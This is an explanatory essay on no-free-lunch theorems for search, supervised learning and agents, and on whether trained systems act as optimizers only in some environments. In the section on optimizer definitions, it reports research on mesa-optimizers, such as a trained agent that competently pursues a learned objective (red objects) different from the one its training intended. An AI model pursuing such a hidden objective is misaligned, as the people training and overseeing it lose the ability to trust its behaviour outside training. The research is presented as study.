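# No-free-lunch theorems and whether learned systems act as optimizers only in some environments

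## The question, and what counts as an optimizer

A no-free-lunch theorem is a proof that all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average across every possible problem of a given kind, with each problem weighted equally. A method that beats the others on some problems must therefore do correspondingly worse on the rest overall.

No-free-lunch theorems are results in pure mathematics, but some people use them to argue that a trained system that steers toward good outcomes in some situations must fail to do so in others. Some go further and argue that its abilities will not extend far beyond its training. Part of this follows from the theorems. The rest depends on assumptions about which situations the system will meet, and the theorems do not supply those assumptions.

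Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) proved the result for supervised learning, the task of inferring a general rule from labeled examples. Roughly, for any two learning algorithms, there are "as many" possible rules on which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as there are rules on which the second does. Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) proved a counterpart for search, in which an algorithm tries one candidate after another and looks for the best score. So a program that always moves uphill is, on average, no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill. Schaffer had published a version of the learning result in 1994, calling it a conservation law. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021), Wolpert credited the phrase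 "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler.

The underlying worry goes back to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that past regularity, however extensive, gives no logical guarantee about the next case. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes his first theorems as, loosely speaking, a formal version of that worry. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a narrower parallel. Hume argued that nobody can prove by logic alone that inference from past to future works, and that nobody can support it from experience without arguing in a circle. The theorems correspond only to the first claim, so they do not by themselves show that people have no good reason to trust one learning method over another.

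### Basic terms

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the main terms. Its *environment* is whatever takes its actions and returns observations and a score. In this example, the environment is an apartment, which turns wheel commands into bumps and camera pictures, together with a count of the grams of dust the robot picks up in an hour. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action from what the robot has observed so far. An engineer could write the policy by hand ("after a bump, turn left"), or an automatic procedure could adjust the controller over thousands of practice runs until the dust count is high. The second approach produces a *learned system*, a program whose behavior comes from training and not from hand-written rules. The *training distribution* is the range of apartments in which the robot practiced and how often each kind came up. For example, most might have been carpeted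 and none might have had a staircase.

Suppose that in every practice apartment the dust lay along the walls and the walls were white. The policies "clean along the walls" and "clean near white surfaces" would both fit the practice runs perfectly, but they would lead to different behavior in an apartment with blue walls and a white rug. Since the practice runs don't favor either policy, something else must make the training procedure settle on one, and that is its *inductive bias*. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for patterns in general. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) lists his "new riddle of induction" alongside Hume's problem as a precursor of the theorems. In machine learning, the point goes back at least to Mitchell in 1980, whose work the reference site *No Free Lunch Theorems* cites for the lesson that learning without any bias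 is futile.

A *prior* is a weighting of possible problems or environments, set before seeing any data. A manufacturer who expects ordinary homes puts nearly all the weight on apartments where dust stays put until something moves it. An even, or uniform, prior gives every possible apartment the same weight, including those where dust jumps out of whichever corner the robot approaches and those where dust follows no pattern. Apartments where dust follows no pattern vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so they carry most of the weight when the theorems "average evenly". Wolpert stresses that he uses the even prior as a tool for comparing methods and does not recommend it as a description of the world.

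### Two meanings of "optimizer"

The word "optimizer" carries two meanings in this debate, and an argument that slides between them can look stronger than it is.

The first meaning concerns behavior. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, which he calls the basin of attraction. The system must keep doing so even when something disturbs it. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate in whatever direction reduces the error. If someone pauses the program halfway and changes the estimate to another number, it still arrives at 1.41421 after it resumes. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a small push puts it in a new orbit and it has no tendency to return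 to the old one.

Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley counts, weakly, since a barrier across the slope is enough to stop it. A ball in the care of a robot whose job is to get it to the bottom counts for more, because a good enough robot can lift the ball over the barrier. (The robot also adds new ways to fail. Flip the wrong bit in its memory and it may do nothing, or carry the ball to the top.)

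Flint treats the valley, ball and robot as one physical system, and he doubts that we can always single out the part that does the optimizing. A tree, for example, grows toward its full height and recovers from lost branches, but no single part of it is responsible. We do want to single out a trained program from its environment, so we adapt the definition slightly. A learned system is an *optimizer by behavior* in a stated set of environments if it reliably brings about high-scoring outcomes there from many starting points.

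The definition needs the phrase "in a stated set of environments" because every basin has an edge, as Flint stresses, and beyond it the system no longer heads for its target. So the definition implies, without any theorem, that every optimizer optimizes only in some environments. The open question for any particular system is how far its basin extends.

The second meaning concerns a system's internal process. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score high on an objective the system explicitly represents. Such a system is an *optimizer by mechanism*. Whether something qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its results. Their standard counterexample is a bottle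 cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, since its designer did that earlier. Flint also excludes the bottle cap, but because it only holds water that is already inside and has no tendency to bring spilled water back.

Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about trained neural networks that run a search of their own, and coined the term *mesa-optimizer* for them ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", one level down). The usual training procedure is also an optimizer by mechanism, since it searches through possible settings of the network for ones that score well. They call this procedure the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer has its own criterion, the mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote and which may differ from the score that training used.

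A system can be either kind of optimizer without being the other. A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the house to 20 from 12 or from 17, and does so again after someone leaves the door open in January, so it is an optimizer by behavior over a decent range of houses and weather. Inside, it has only a comparison and a switch, with no list of options and no ranking. If an electrician connects it to the air conditioner by mistake, the device is the same inside, but it now turns on the cooling whenever the house is too cold and makes the house colder than it would have been with no thermostat.

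A chess engine shows the reverse. It examines possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and chooses the move that leads to the best position by its own scoring. Suppose that the feed that tells it where the pieces stand has broken and reports every knight as a bishop. The search runs as before, through just as many positions, and the engine loses, or attempts illegal moves. It is still an optimizer by mechanism, with very little to show for it on the board. (An ordinary engine of this kind is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote the search by hand. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* conjectures that a plain network that trained its way to strong chess would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.)

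A system can also score poorly on the intended task while competently pursuing something else. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to the doors, skillfully find its way to the red objects, or fail. If it goes to the red objects, its score for reaching doors collapses, but it still navigates mazes well. A low score outside training is therefore weak evidence that a system has stopped pursuing anything.

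Inferring the objective from the behavior does not avoid this problem without further restrictions. As the same paper points out, any object perfectly "optimizes" the objective of doing exactly what it does, so even a bottle cap would count as an optimizer. The behavioral definition is informative only if one fixes the score before looking at the system. The no-free-lunch argument does this too, since it compares policies by a score that belongs to the environment.

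### The argument in five steps

With those meanings in place, the argument from the theorems to the limits of trained systems runs as follows.

1. Averaged evenly over all possible environments, every policy gets the same score.
2. To act as an optimizer in some environments is to beat a baseline there, for instance the score from acting at random.
3. So a system that acts as an optimizer in some environments falls below that baseline in others.
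4. So it optimizes only in environments like those of its training.
5. So its capabilities will not generalize far.

This is a reconstruction. Different writers assert different steps, and several who accept the early ones reject the last.

Wolpert and Macready state the third step explicitly for search: an algorithm that does better than random search on one class of problems must do worse than random search on the rest. They also warn researchers to be "very wary" of generalizing from a few test problems to others. This is about as close as they come to steps 4 and 5, but the warning is about reporting results for search algorithms, a much narrower subject than how trained systems will behave.

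More recent papers go further, or at least in other directions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) starts from equal average performance over all "target functions or environments" and concludes that there is no such thing as general learning independent of some particular range of tasks. This is a claim about what the word "general" can mean, and it leaves open how broad a range one system might cover. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) also begins with an even weighting over environments, and observes that any given policy is optimal in only a small subset of them. This looks like step 4. But being optimal is a far stricter condition than beating a random baseline, and a small subset of all conceivable environments need not resemble anyone's training distribution. (The paper wants the observation for another purpose, to work out how much one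 learns about an environment from knowing which policy is best in it.)

The Effective Altruism Forum explainer *what are the no free lunch theorems* reports that some people infer from the theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about artificial general intelligence are overblown, but it rejects this inference. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* accepts that nothing could act intelligently in all possible universes, but replies that builders only have to make something that works in one.

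If step 1 holds, steps 2 and 3 follow by arithmetic. When every policy has the same average performance across environments, a policy that beats the average in some environments must fall below it in others. Step 1 needs care because the original theorems cover prediction and search, where the problem does not react to what the system does, whereas a robot's actions change what it sees next.

The larger gap is between steps 3 and 4. Equal averages don't determine where the deficit lies or how thinly it is spread. The vacuum cleaner's large advantage in ordinary apartments could be offset by tiny shortfalls in an enormous number of apartments where dust moves away from robots. The theorems also don't depend on training, and hold equally for a thermostat that nobody trained. A conclusion about "environments like those of its training" requires a measure of similarity between environments and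 a claim that performance falls as similarity does. An even average provides neither, because it gives equal weight to the apartment next door and to one where events follow no pattern. Step 3 therefore doesn't rule out a robot that trained on carpeted apartments, does well in a warehouse, and gets stuck in a familiar living room after someone adds a mirror.

Step 4 also uses "optimizes" ambiguously. If the word describes behavior, step 4 is a claim about scores outside training, which is at least the kind of thing the theorems concern. If it describes mechanism, step 4 claims that a system's internal search stops running when the surroundings become unfamiliar. Average scores have no bearing on that claim, and the chess engine with the broken feed is a counterexample to it.

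Step 5 also needs a prior over the environments that the system will actually meet. If its losses fall almost entirely in apartments that nobody will ever build, its capabilities could still generalize widely in practice. But Wolpert insists that the real world's uneven weighting, by itself, establishes nothing about which method to use in it. Anyone who expects the capabilities to generalize also has to explain which regularities the new environments share with the old ones, and why this system's inductive bias suits them.

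## What the theorems prove for search and for learning from examples

The first step of the argument is that every method gets the same average score. One classical theorem proves this for search and another proves it for learning from examples. Both proofs treat the values a method has not yet seen as random, like fair coin flips.

### The search theorem

A search is over a finite set of points, each with a value that stays hidden until the point is checked. A *function* assigns a value to every point. A search method uses the points it has checked and their values to choose the next point, and it never checks the same point twice. A performance measure is any rule that turns the list of values found into a score, such as the best value so far, the average, or the number of checks before the first success.

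Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem as follows. For any two methods A and B, any number of looks m, any performance measure c and any score k,

$$\sum_f \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,A))\big) = \sum_f \delta\big(k,\, c(Y(f,m,B))\big)$$

Here f runs over all possible functions, Y(f,m,A) is the list of values that A finds on f in m looks, and δ is 1 when its two entries match and 0 otherwise. Each side therefore counts the functions on which a method scores exactly k, and the two counts are equal. This is a stronger result than equal averages, because if A gets a perfect score on 37 functions, so does B, though usually not on the same 37.

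To prove the theorem, we pick a function at random, with every function equally likely. We can do this by flipping a coin for each point and writing down the result, or by rolling a die if there are more than two possible values. Nothing changes if we put off each flip until the method looks at that point. Whatever the method has seen, and however it chose where to look, the value it finds is a fresh flip. After m looks, every method has m fresh flips. The score depends only on those flips, so any given score is equally likely for every method. Toussaint proves the theorem this way in a few lines of his lecture slides, *No Free Lunch* (2024). He calls it almost trivial and thinks the hard part is deciding how to interpret it.

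A small example of the theorem uses three points, a, b and c, each with value 0 or 1. This gives eight functions, and 011 means the one with 0 at a, 1 at b and 1 at c. The aim is to find a 1 within two looks, so a method fails only if both looks give 0. The first look gives 0 on four of the eight functions, and whichever point the method checks next, two of those four have another 0 there. So every method succeeds on six of the eight functions. Looking at a and then b fails on 000 and 001, and looking at c and then b fails on 000 and 100.

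On four of the eight functions (000, 001, 011 and 111), the values never fall from a to b to c. A method that can check only one point finds a 1 on three of these if it checks c, but on only one if it checks a. On the other four functions (010, 100, 101 and 110), these counts are reversed. Someone who knew that values never fall would check c, but over all eight functions, checking c finds a 1 on four, the same number as checking a.

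*Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) points out that the theorem does not cover methods that revisit points. For example, a method that looks at point a twice finds a 1 on only four of the eight functions, so it is worse than the others. Many popular methods revisit points, including the standard forms of evolutionary algorithms and simulated annealing, although Igel and Toussaint note that keeping a record of visited points fixes this. The score also ignores how much computation a method spends deciding where to look.

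The set of points must also be finite. Toussaint reports an argument by Auger and Teytaud that on a continuous space no properly defined probability distribution over functions can meet the theorem's condition. He thinks the practical lesson still holds, because no method can search intelligently if the value at one point gives no information about values some distance away. Finally, evaluating one point must not change the values at the others, and this isn't guaranteed for a policy that acts over time.

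### The learning theorem

Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the learning theorem with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. Suppose the learner has tasted six kinds. The other two could turn out in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of the four, one right in two, and neither right in the last, so its error averaged over the four is one half.

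For any training set that leaves some cases out, every learning method likewise has an expected error rate of one half on the unseen cases, if we average evenly over all possible labelings. The coin-flip argument proves this too. The unseen labels are like flips that haven't happened yet, so the training data carry no information about them.

We can also reveal the values at a, b and c in order and have the learner guess each one before seeing it. Its guess can depend on what it has seen so far, which may be nothing, 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 or 11. With two possible guesses in each of these seven cases, there are 128 guessing rules. Each rule makes no mistakes on one function, one mistake on three functions, two mistakes on three, and three mistakes on one. These counts are the same whether the rule guesses that the last value will repeat or that it will change.

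The theorem counts errors only on unseen cases because otherwise a learner that memorized its examples would beat one that ignored them. Wolpert excludes both seen cases and repeated looks in search so that a method gets no credit for repeating what it already knows. In large problems the exclusion often makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald consider cases with 40 yes-or-no features, where every combination is equally likely and the learner has up to a million examples. The error rates on unseen cases and on all cases then differ by less than about one in a million, since a new case almost never repeats an old one.

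The tie also depends on the measure of error. Suppose the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the learner may answer with any number from 0 to 1, and the error is the squared distance from the truth. Always answering 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 per case, while answering 0 or 1 gives an average error of 0.5. So 0.5 is the better answer, with no assumption about the world beyond the even weighting itself. Wolpert acknowledges "free lunches" of this kind for some measures of error.

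### Performance as fit between method and world

Wolpert thinks that the main value of the theorems lies in a formula behind them, which holds for any weighting of functions. Write P(f) for the probability that the world presents function f. The probability that method A scores k after m looks is then

$$P(k \mid A, m) = \sum_f P(f)\, D_A(f)$$

where D_A(f) is 1 if A scores k on f and 0 if it doesn't. Mathematicians call a sum like this an inner product: put two lists side by side, multiply them entry by entry, and add up the results. The list D_A describes the method and contains nothing about the world. The list P describes the world and contains nothing about the method. A method does well when the functions it handles well are the probable ones. Wolpert's example is the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have put thousands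 of person-years into it, and he presumes that the resulting methods fit the kinds of instances that those researchers care about, even though nobody starts by writing down a distribution.

In the three-point example, suppose the four non-decreasing functions share a total probability p equally, and the other four share the rest equally. The theorem does not determine p. Looking first at c finds a 1 with probability ¼ + p/2, and looking first at a does so with probability ¾ − p/2. These are equal at p = ½, which is the no-free-lunch case. At p = 0.9, starting at c succeeds 70% of the time and starting at a succeeds 30% of the time.

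Wolpert proves that methods still tie when one accounts for uncertainty about the distribution P by averaging evenly over all possible distributions. In 1996 he took such results to show that the even weighting of functions is the average case rather than an unusual one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that anyone who doubts that all functions deserve equal weight can just as well doubt that all distributions do.

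Wolpert applies the theorem to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose among learning methods. The researcher holds back part of the data, trains each candidate method on the rest, and keeps the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation keeps the candidate that makes the most errors. Given the same candidates, each procedure turns data into predictions, so each is itself a learning method and the theorem applies to it. Anti-cross-validation therefore beats cross-validation on "as many" functions as the reverse, if we weight each win by its size.

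This is easy to check on the three points. Let the two candidates be "always 0" and "always 1", and let the data be the values at a and b. If both values are 1, cross-validation keeps "always 1" and predicts a 1 at c, which is right for 111 and wrong for 110. If both are 0, it is right for 000 and wrong for 001. If the values at a and b differ, the candidates tie. So each procedure does better than the other on two functions.

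Wolpert argues that the preference for cross-validation over anti-cross-validation rests on some assumption about which functions occur in the world, and that nobody has written that assumption down. Scientists argue about other assumptions, such as a preference for smooth functions or simple hypotheses, but not this one. Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and he can hardly imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

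### Smaller sets on which all methods tie

The original theorem covers the set of all functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley worked out exactly which smaller sets behave the same way. If every function in a set has equal weight, all search methods tie on that set, for every performance measure, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that when the values of any function in the set are shuffled among the points, the result is also in the set.

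The set {001, 010, 100} is closed under permutation. Each of its functions has exactly one 1, but knowing this does not help anyone find it, and every non-repeating method needs two looks on average. More generally, Igel and Toussaint report that if n of N points are good, any non-repeating method needs (N + 1)/(n + 1) looks on average to find the first good one. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why. Even if we know how many unseen points have each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely. The coin-flip argument therefore assumes more than it needs, because the values in this set depend on each other (a 1 at a means a 0 at b) and all the methods still perform equally well on average. If 100 is removed from the set, they no longer do, because a first look at a is wasted.

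Closed sets are rare. In the three-point example, the functions fall into four groups by their number of 1s, and a closed set must contain all of a group or none of it, so 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. The set of four non-decreasing functions is not closed, because it includes 001 but not 010. With four points, 31 of 65,535 sets are closed, and with five, 63 of about 4.3 billion are. Igel and Toussaint proved in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* that closed sets make up a negligible share in general.

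Counting sets doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies in practice, because a count gives every set equal weight, and real problems don't come from a random draw of sets any more than they come from a random draw of functions. Igel and Toussaint recognize this and offer a second reason to doubt that the theorem applies, which doesn't rely on counting. Suppose that some points are neighbors, and that the functions of interest never jump between neighbors by the full range of values, as on a height map where no valley floor touches a summit. Some shuffles would put the summit right next to the valley floor, so a set of such maps can't be closed. They call the result a "Free Appetizer". Some method does beat another on the set, but one still has to find out which.

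The theorems also cover priors that give functions unequal probabilities. All search methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions with the same values in a different order have the same probability. A prior can therefore be very uneven without favoring any method. For example, suppose each of three points independently has the value 1 with probability 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The function 111 is then 729 times as probable as 000, but no search method does better on average than another.

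### The worst-case version

Unlike the theorems so far, a second family of results needs no weights on functions. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, calls these results absolute and quotes a typical one from the standard textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David: for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. In their version, the learner sees at most half of the possible cases, and its expected error on that task is above one quarter, while the other learner's is zero.

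An older construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows how such a task can arise. For any program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s one step at a time, we can build a sequence in which each entry is the opposite of the program's prediction. The program is wrong every time, but another program can generate this sequence and so predict it perfectly. Putnam adds that one can always build a program that learns both this sequence and everything the first one could learn, so no program is the best.

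Belot proves results like this for a range of setups. Some are "evil twin" results, in which each method has a counterpart that succeeds only where the first one fails. Others are "better-but-no-best" results like Putnam's. Belot also shows that failure is far more common than success. Suppose a learner succeeds on an infinite sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. After its last mistake, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is fixed by a finite opening stretch. We could list all the finite stretches, but no list can contain all infinite sequences, so the learner succeeds on only countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. Similar results hold, with a more delicate notion of size, even if both the learner and the sequence have to be computable.

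The absolute results are harder to dispute than the averaged theorem because they don't depend on a choice of weights, but they support less of the argument about trained systems. They guarantee that any learner fails in some case where another would succeed. They don't establish how often a learner will meet such a case, because a sequence that is typical among all conceivable sequences need not be typical of those the learner meets. They also don't make all learners equal, since, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, some learners are strictly better than others even in a setting with no best learner.

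### Can a learning method still be justified?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the worst-case theorem but reject the claim that all learning methods are equivalent. They argue that the even weighting already assumes that learning is impossible, because under it the next label is still fifty-fifty however many examples we have seen. They quote Rao and colleagues, who described this in 1995 as "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Naturally, all methods tie in such a universe. Wolpert had argued that anyone who favors a particular method must show that the world suits it, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden of proof is on Wolpert to show why anyone should accept his weighting.

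They also make a positive argument for standard learning methods. Many of these methods take two inputs, the data and a *model*, such as a list of candidate rules. The user supplies the model, which carries the inductive bias. It makes little sense to ask whether such a method works in general, but we can ask whether it does as well as possible with the model it gets. Cross-validation meets this standard. They analyze a simplified version that trains m candidates on the first half of n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the second half. On average, its error exceeds that of the best candidate by at most √(ln m / n), which is 1.5 percentage points for ten candidates and 10,000 examples. Anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the most errors, comes equally close to the error of the worst candidate.

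How can this be true if the two procedures tie on average? Sterkenburg and Grünwald work out the answer for a close relative of cross-validation, which picks from a fixed list the rule with the fewest training errors. Under the even weighting, once there is plenty of data, the best and the worst rule on the list are both wrong almost exactly half the time. There is nothing to gain from finding the best one. And if the reverse procedure, which picks the rule with the most errors, ever comes out ahead, then all the rules on the list must be nearly useless and its lead must be tiny. So the sensible procedure wins by a lot on some functions and loses by a sliver on a huge number of others. (On the three points the wins were the same size, but there the scientists had only two examples.)

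The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and that assumption fails when a trained system enters an unfamiliar environment. It also leaves the choice of model unjustified, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that a full defense of that choice leads back to Hume's problem. Deep learning fits their account less well than cross-validation does. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so the model by itself rules out very little. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to settle on solutions that are simple in some sense. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that in deep learning one can't cleanly separate the method from its bias.

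### Why "no better than random" need not mean "bad"

The argument about trained systems uses random behavior as its baseline. *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (English, 2000) shows that a search that only matches this baseline often still succeeds.

Almost every function on a large set of points is close to patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the full table of its values can generate that table. Fewer than 1 in 2^k tables can be generated by a program more than k bits shorter than the table itself. Among functions that assign a 32-bit number to every 32-bit number, fewer than 1 in 2^134,000,000 have a table that a program even 0.1% shorter can generate. A learner's guesses about a patternless function are right only by chance, unless the learner is itself an enormous program.

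Search can still do well on a patternless function, because good values are as common as bad ones and scattered everywhere, so checking points at random soon finds one. By the formula above, finding a value in the top 1% takes about 100 checks on average, whether there are a million points or a trillion. Search is hard on "needle in a haystack" functions, which have one good value and bad values everywhere else. With a million points, any method needs about half a million checks on average to find the needle. Yet English notes that these functions are the simplest to describe, apart from constant ones.

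A search method that drops to the level of random search on patternless functions will therefore still find good values there, though probably not the best one, whereas a learner that drops to chance has learned nothing about the cases it hasn't seen.

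## What the theorems prove for systems that act in an environment

The search theorem doesn't directly cover policies, because an action can change what later actions will lead to, as when a robot knocks over a lamp. To extend the theorem to policies, we have to describe environments in a way that allows for such changes.

### Why all policies tie

The solution is to replace points with histories of actions. Suppose a machine has a left button (L) and a right button (R), and each press gives a reward of 0 or 1. The machine's table has one entry for pressing L first, another for pressing L and then R, another for R and then L, and so on. If pressing L breaks the right button, the table has a 1 for pressing R first and a 0 for pressing R after L.

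A history gets longer with every step, so a policy never reads the same entry twice. If every table is equally likely, each entry is a separate fair coin flip, so the coin-flip argument for search also applies here, and every policy earns an average total reward of n/2 over n steps. The table can also give the policy an observation at each step, but this doesn't help, because when all tables are equally likely, observations carry no information about later rewards.

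Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved a no-free-lunch result for finite state machines, environments that move among a fixed number of internal states. His proof requires that no state ever occurs twice. If a machine gives a reward of 0 for some action in some state, changing only that reward to 1 produces a second machine. An agent behaves identically in both machines until it reaches that state, and because the state never recurs, the change can't affect whether the agent gets there. Across all such machines, every possible reward is therefore equally common at each step, and every agent's average reward equals the mean of the possible rewards.

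Hibbard points out that the physical universe satisfies this condition, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. The even weighting of environments is unrealistic, however, and Hibbard concludes that a useful measure of intelligence has to weight them unequally.

### A case small enough to count

With two buttons and two steps, a table has six entries (L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR), each worth 0 or 1 point, which makes 64 possible environments. Every policy averages 1 point over them. Every policy that always acts the same way on the same history gets 0 points in 16 environments, 1 point in 32, and 2 points in 16.

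Three policies all press L first. *Repeat-if-paid* presses the same button again if it paid and switches otherwise. *Always-left* presses L again either way. *Switch-if-paid* switches buttons if the first press paid and repeats it otherwise.

In four "steady" environments, each button gives the same number of points every time the policy presses it. Repeat-if-paid gets 0 points if neither button gives any, 1 if only R does, and 2 if L does, whether or not R does. It averages 1.25 points, compared with 1.00 for always-left and 0.75 for switch-if-paid.

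Each policy must collect exactly 64 points over the 64 environments. Repeat-if-paid collects 5 of them in the four steady environments, so it collects 59 in the other 60. The average in those 60 environments is 59/60 for repeat-if-paid, 60/60 for always-left and 61/60 for switch-if-paid. Repeat-if-paid therefore leads always-left by a quarter of a point per environment in the steady environments but trails it by a sixtieth of a point per environment in the rest.

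The missing point was lost in four of the other 60 environments. In these "reversing" environments, each button's payment on the second step is the opposite of its payment on the first.

| Policy | 4 steady | 4 reversing | Other 56 | All 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-if-paid | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always-left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Switch-if-paid | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

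Step 3 of the argument is therefore true here, since a policy that beats the baseline in some environments falls below it in others. But we can infer little from this about how much the policy will lose in practice. Repeat-if-paid loses one point in 60 rounds for someone who meets the 60 other environments equally often, but one point in four rounds for someone who meets only reversing environments. The loss comes from environments that violate the policy's assumption that payments stay the same. Across the remaining 56, gains and losses cancel out, so none of the three policies has an advantage.

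With more steps, the average loss gets even smaller. For ten steps, the table has 2,046 entries and there are about 10^616 environments. If repeat-if-paid applies its rule after every press, it averages 7.25 points in the four steady environments, where the baseline is 5. Its total lead there is 9 points, so it falls only 9 points below the baseline over all the other environments combined.

The steady environments also show why Hibbard needs his condition. They are all the environments we can build from a machine that has one state and returns to it after every press. With these machines weighted equally, repeat-if-paid averages 1.25 and always-left averages 1.00. The policies don't tie because what the agent learns in a state is still true when that state comes back.

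*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* proves a related tie for environments where states can recur, but it covers only fixed rules that assign one action to each state and never learn. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such rules. If all possible transition probabilities are equally likely, each rule is the single best one in an equal share of environments. This is because, if one rule is best in an environment, a second rule becomes best when the effects of their actions are swapped in every state where the two rules differ. With ten states and four actions there are 1,048,576 rules, so each is best in about one environment in a million. An agent that recorded where its actions led could, given enough time, do better on average than any of these fixed rules.

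### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Some limits on agents don't depend on how we weight environments. Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. In environment A, the left door leads to a room that gives 1 point per step forever, and the right door leads to a fatal drop. In environment B, the outcomes are swapped. An agent that chooses the left door with probability p survives with probability p in A and 1 − p in B. These probabilities add up to 1, so no policy can guarantee a better than even chance of survival in both environments.

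Learning doesn't help, because the agent finds out which door is fatal only by opening one. *Regret* is how far an agent's score falls short of the best attainable score in that environment. Over 1,000 steps, choosing the wrong door leads to a regret of 1,000 points if the door is fatal, but only a couple of points if the agent can walk back out.

Researchers call a region that an agent can't leave a *trap*. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, rules out traps by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) makes a similar assumption, that the true environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes. It shows that the average regret per step of a method called Thompson sampling then shrinks toward zero. The method picks an environment at random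 according to its current beliefs, acts as well as possible for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

Without such an assumption, even basic standards of good performance can fail to rule out any policy. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike shows that over all computable environments (those that a computer program could simulate), every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that walks into the same wall forever. This is because any policy that acts differently from a given one does worse than it in some environment where that difference lowers its reward.

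The two-door example works only because the agent can't tell A from B. If the fatal door has a warning sign, a policy that can read it survives in both environments. For a trained system, the limit therefore depends on how often fatal choices come without a warning that the system has learned to recognize.

### Environments that do the opposite

An environment can also be designed so that a particular agent does badly. Hibbard describes one that contains a table of everything the agent might do in its first n steps. At each of those steps, it gives the agent a reward of 0 and some rival a reward of 1. Hibbard applies this to AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment, but the method works against any policy whose actions the environment can predict. The construction is the same as Putnam's, with rewards in place of predictions.

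Choosing at random partly protects an agent. If the rewards in a two-button environment can depend on the agent's probabilities but not on the outcome of each random choice, an agent that flips a fair coin gets half the available reward on average, which is still well below what the rival gets.

Such an environment can make an agent fail without changing anything inside it. *Unsuccessful agents*, a short wiki article, describes an agent whose environment works out its goal and does the opposite. It also lists agents that have no input or output, agents that can't see what matters to their values, and agents whose range of possible models doesn't fit their world. The article argues that all of these are still agents if they run a real procedure for maximizing some value. They remain optimizers by mechanism, like the chess engine with the broken feed.

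For any predictable policy, however well designed, 1 in 1,024 of the ten-step tables gives no reward at any step. This fraction is a poor guide to how often a real system would meet such an environment, because real adversarial environments usually come from people or programs that study a system and look for its weaknesses.

### An agent that tries everything

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that an agent called Inq, which looks only a limited distance ahead, eventually acts optimally in any computable environment. Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

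This doesn't contradict the two-door example, because "optimal" here means doing as well as possible from the agent's current position. An agent at the bottom of the drop is optimal in this sense because no other policy could do better from there.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that the true environment offers no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal agent will either cause the event with probability 1 or reach a point where it no longer has any recognizable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, however destruction is defined, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

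The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it keeps returning to a cliff but jumps off only a finite number of times, say seven. A second environment could be the same as the true one except that the eighth jump leads to maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this environment, and nothing the agent has seen rules it out. An agent that never makes the eighth jump is not optimal there, which contradicts the assumption that it is eventually optimal in every environment a program could simulate. The same reasoning applies to every later jump, so the agent must keep jumping. If each jump has even a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 jumps is about 1 in 22,000.

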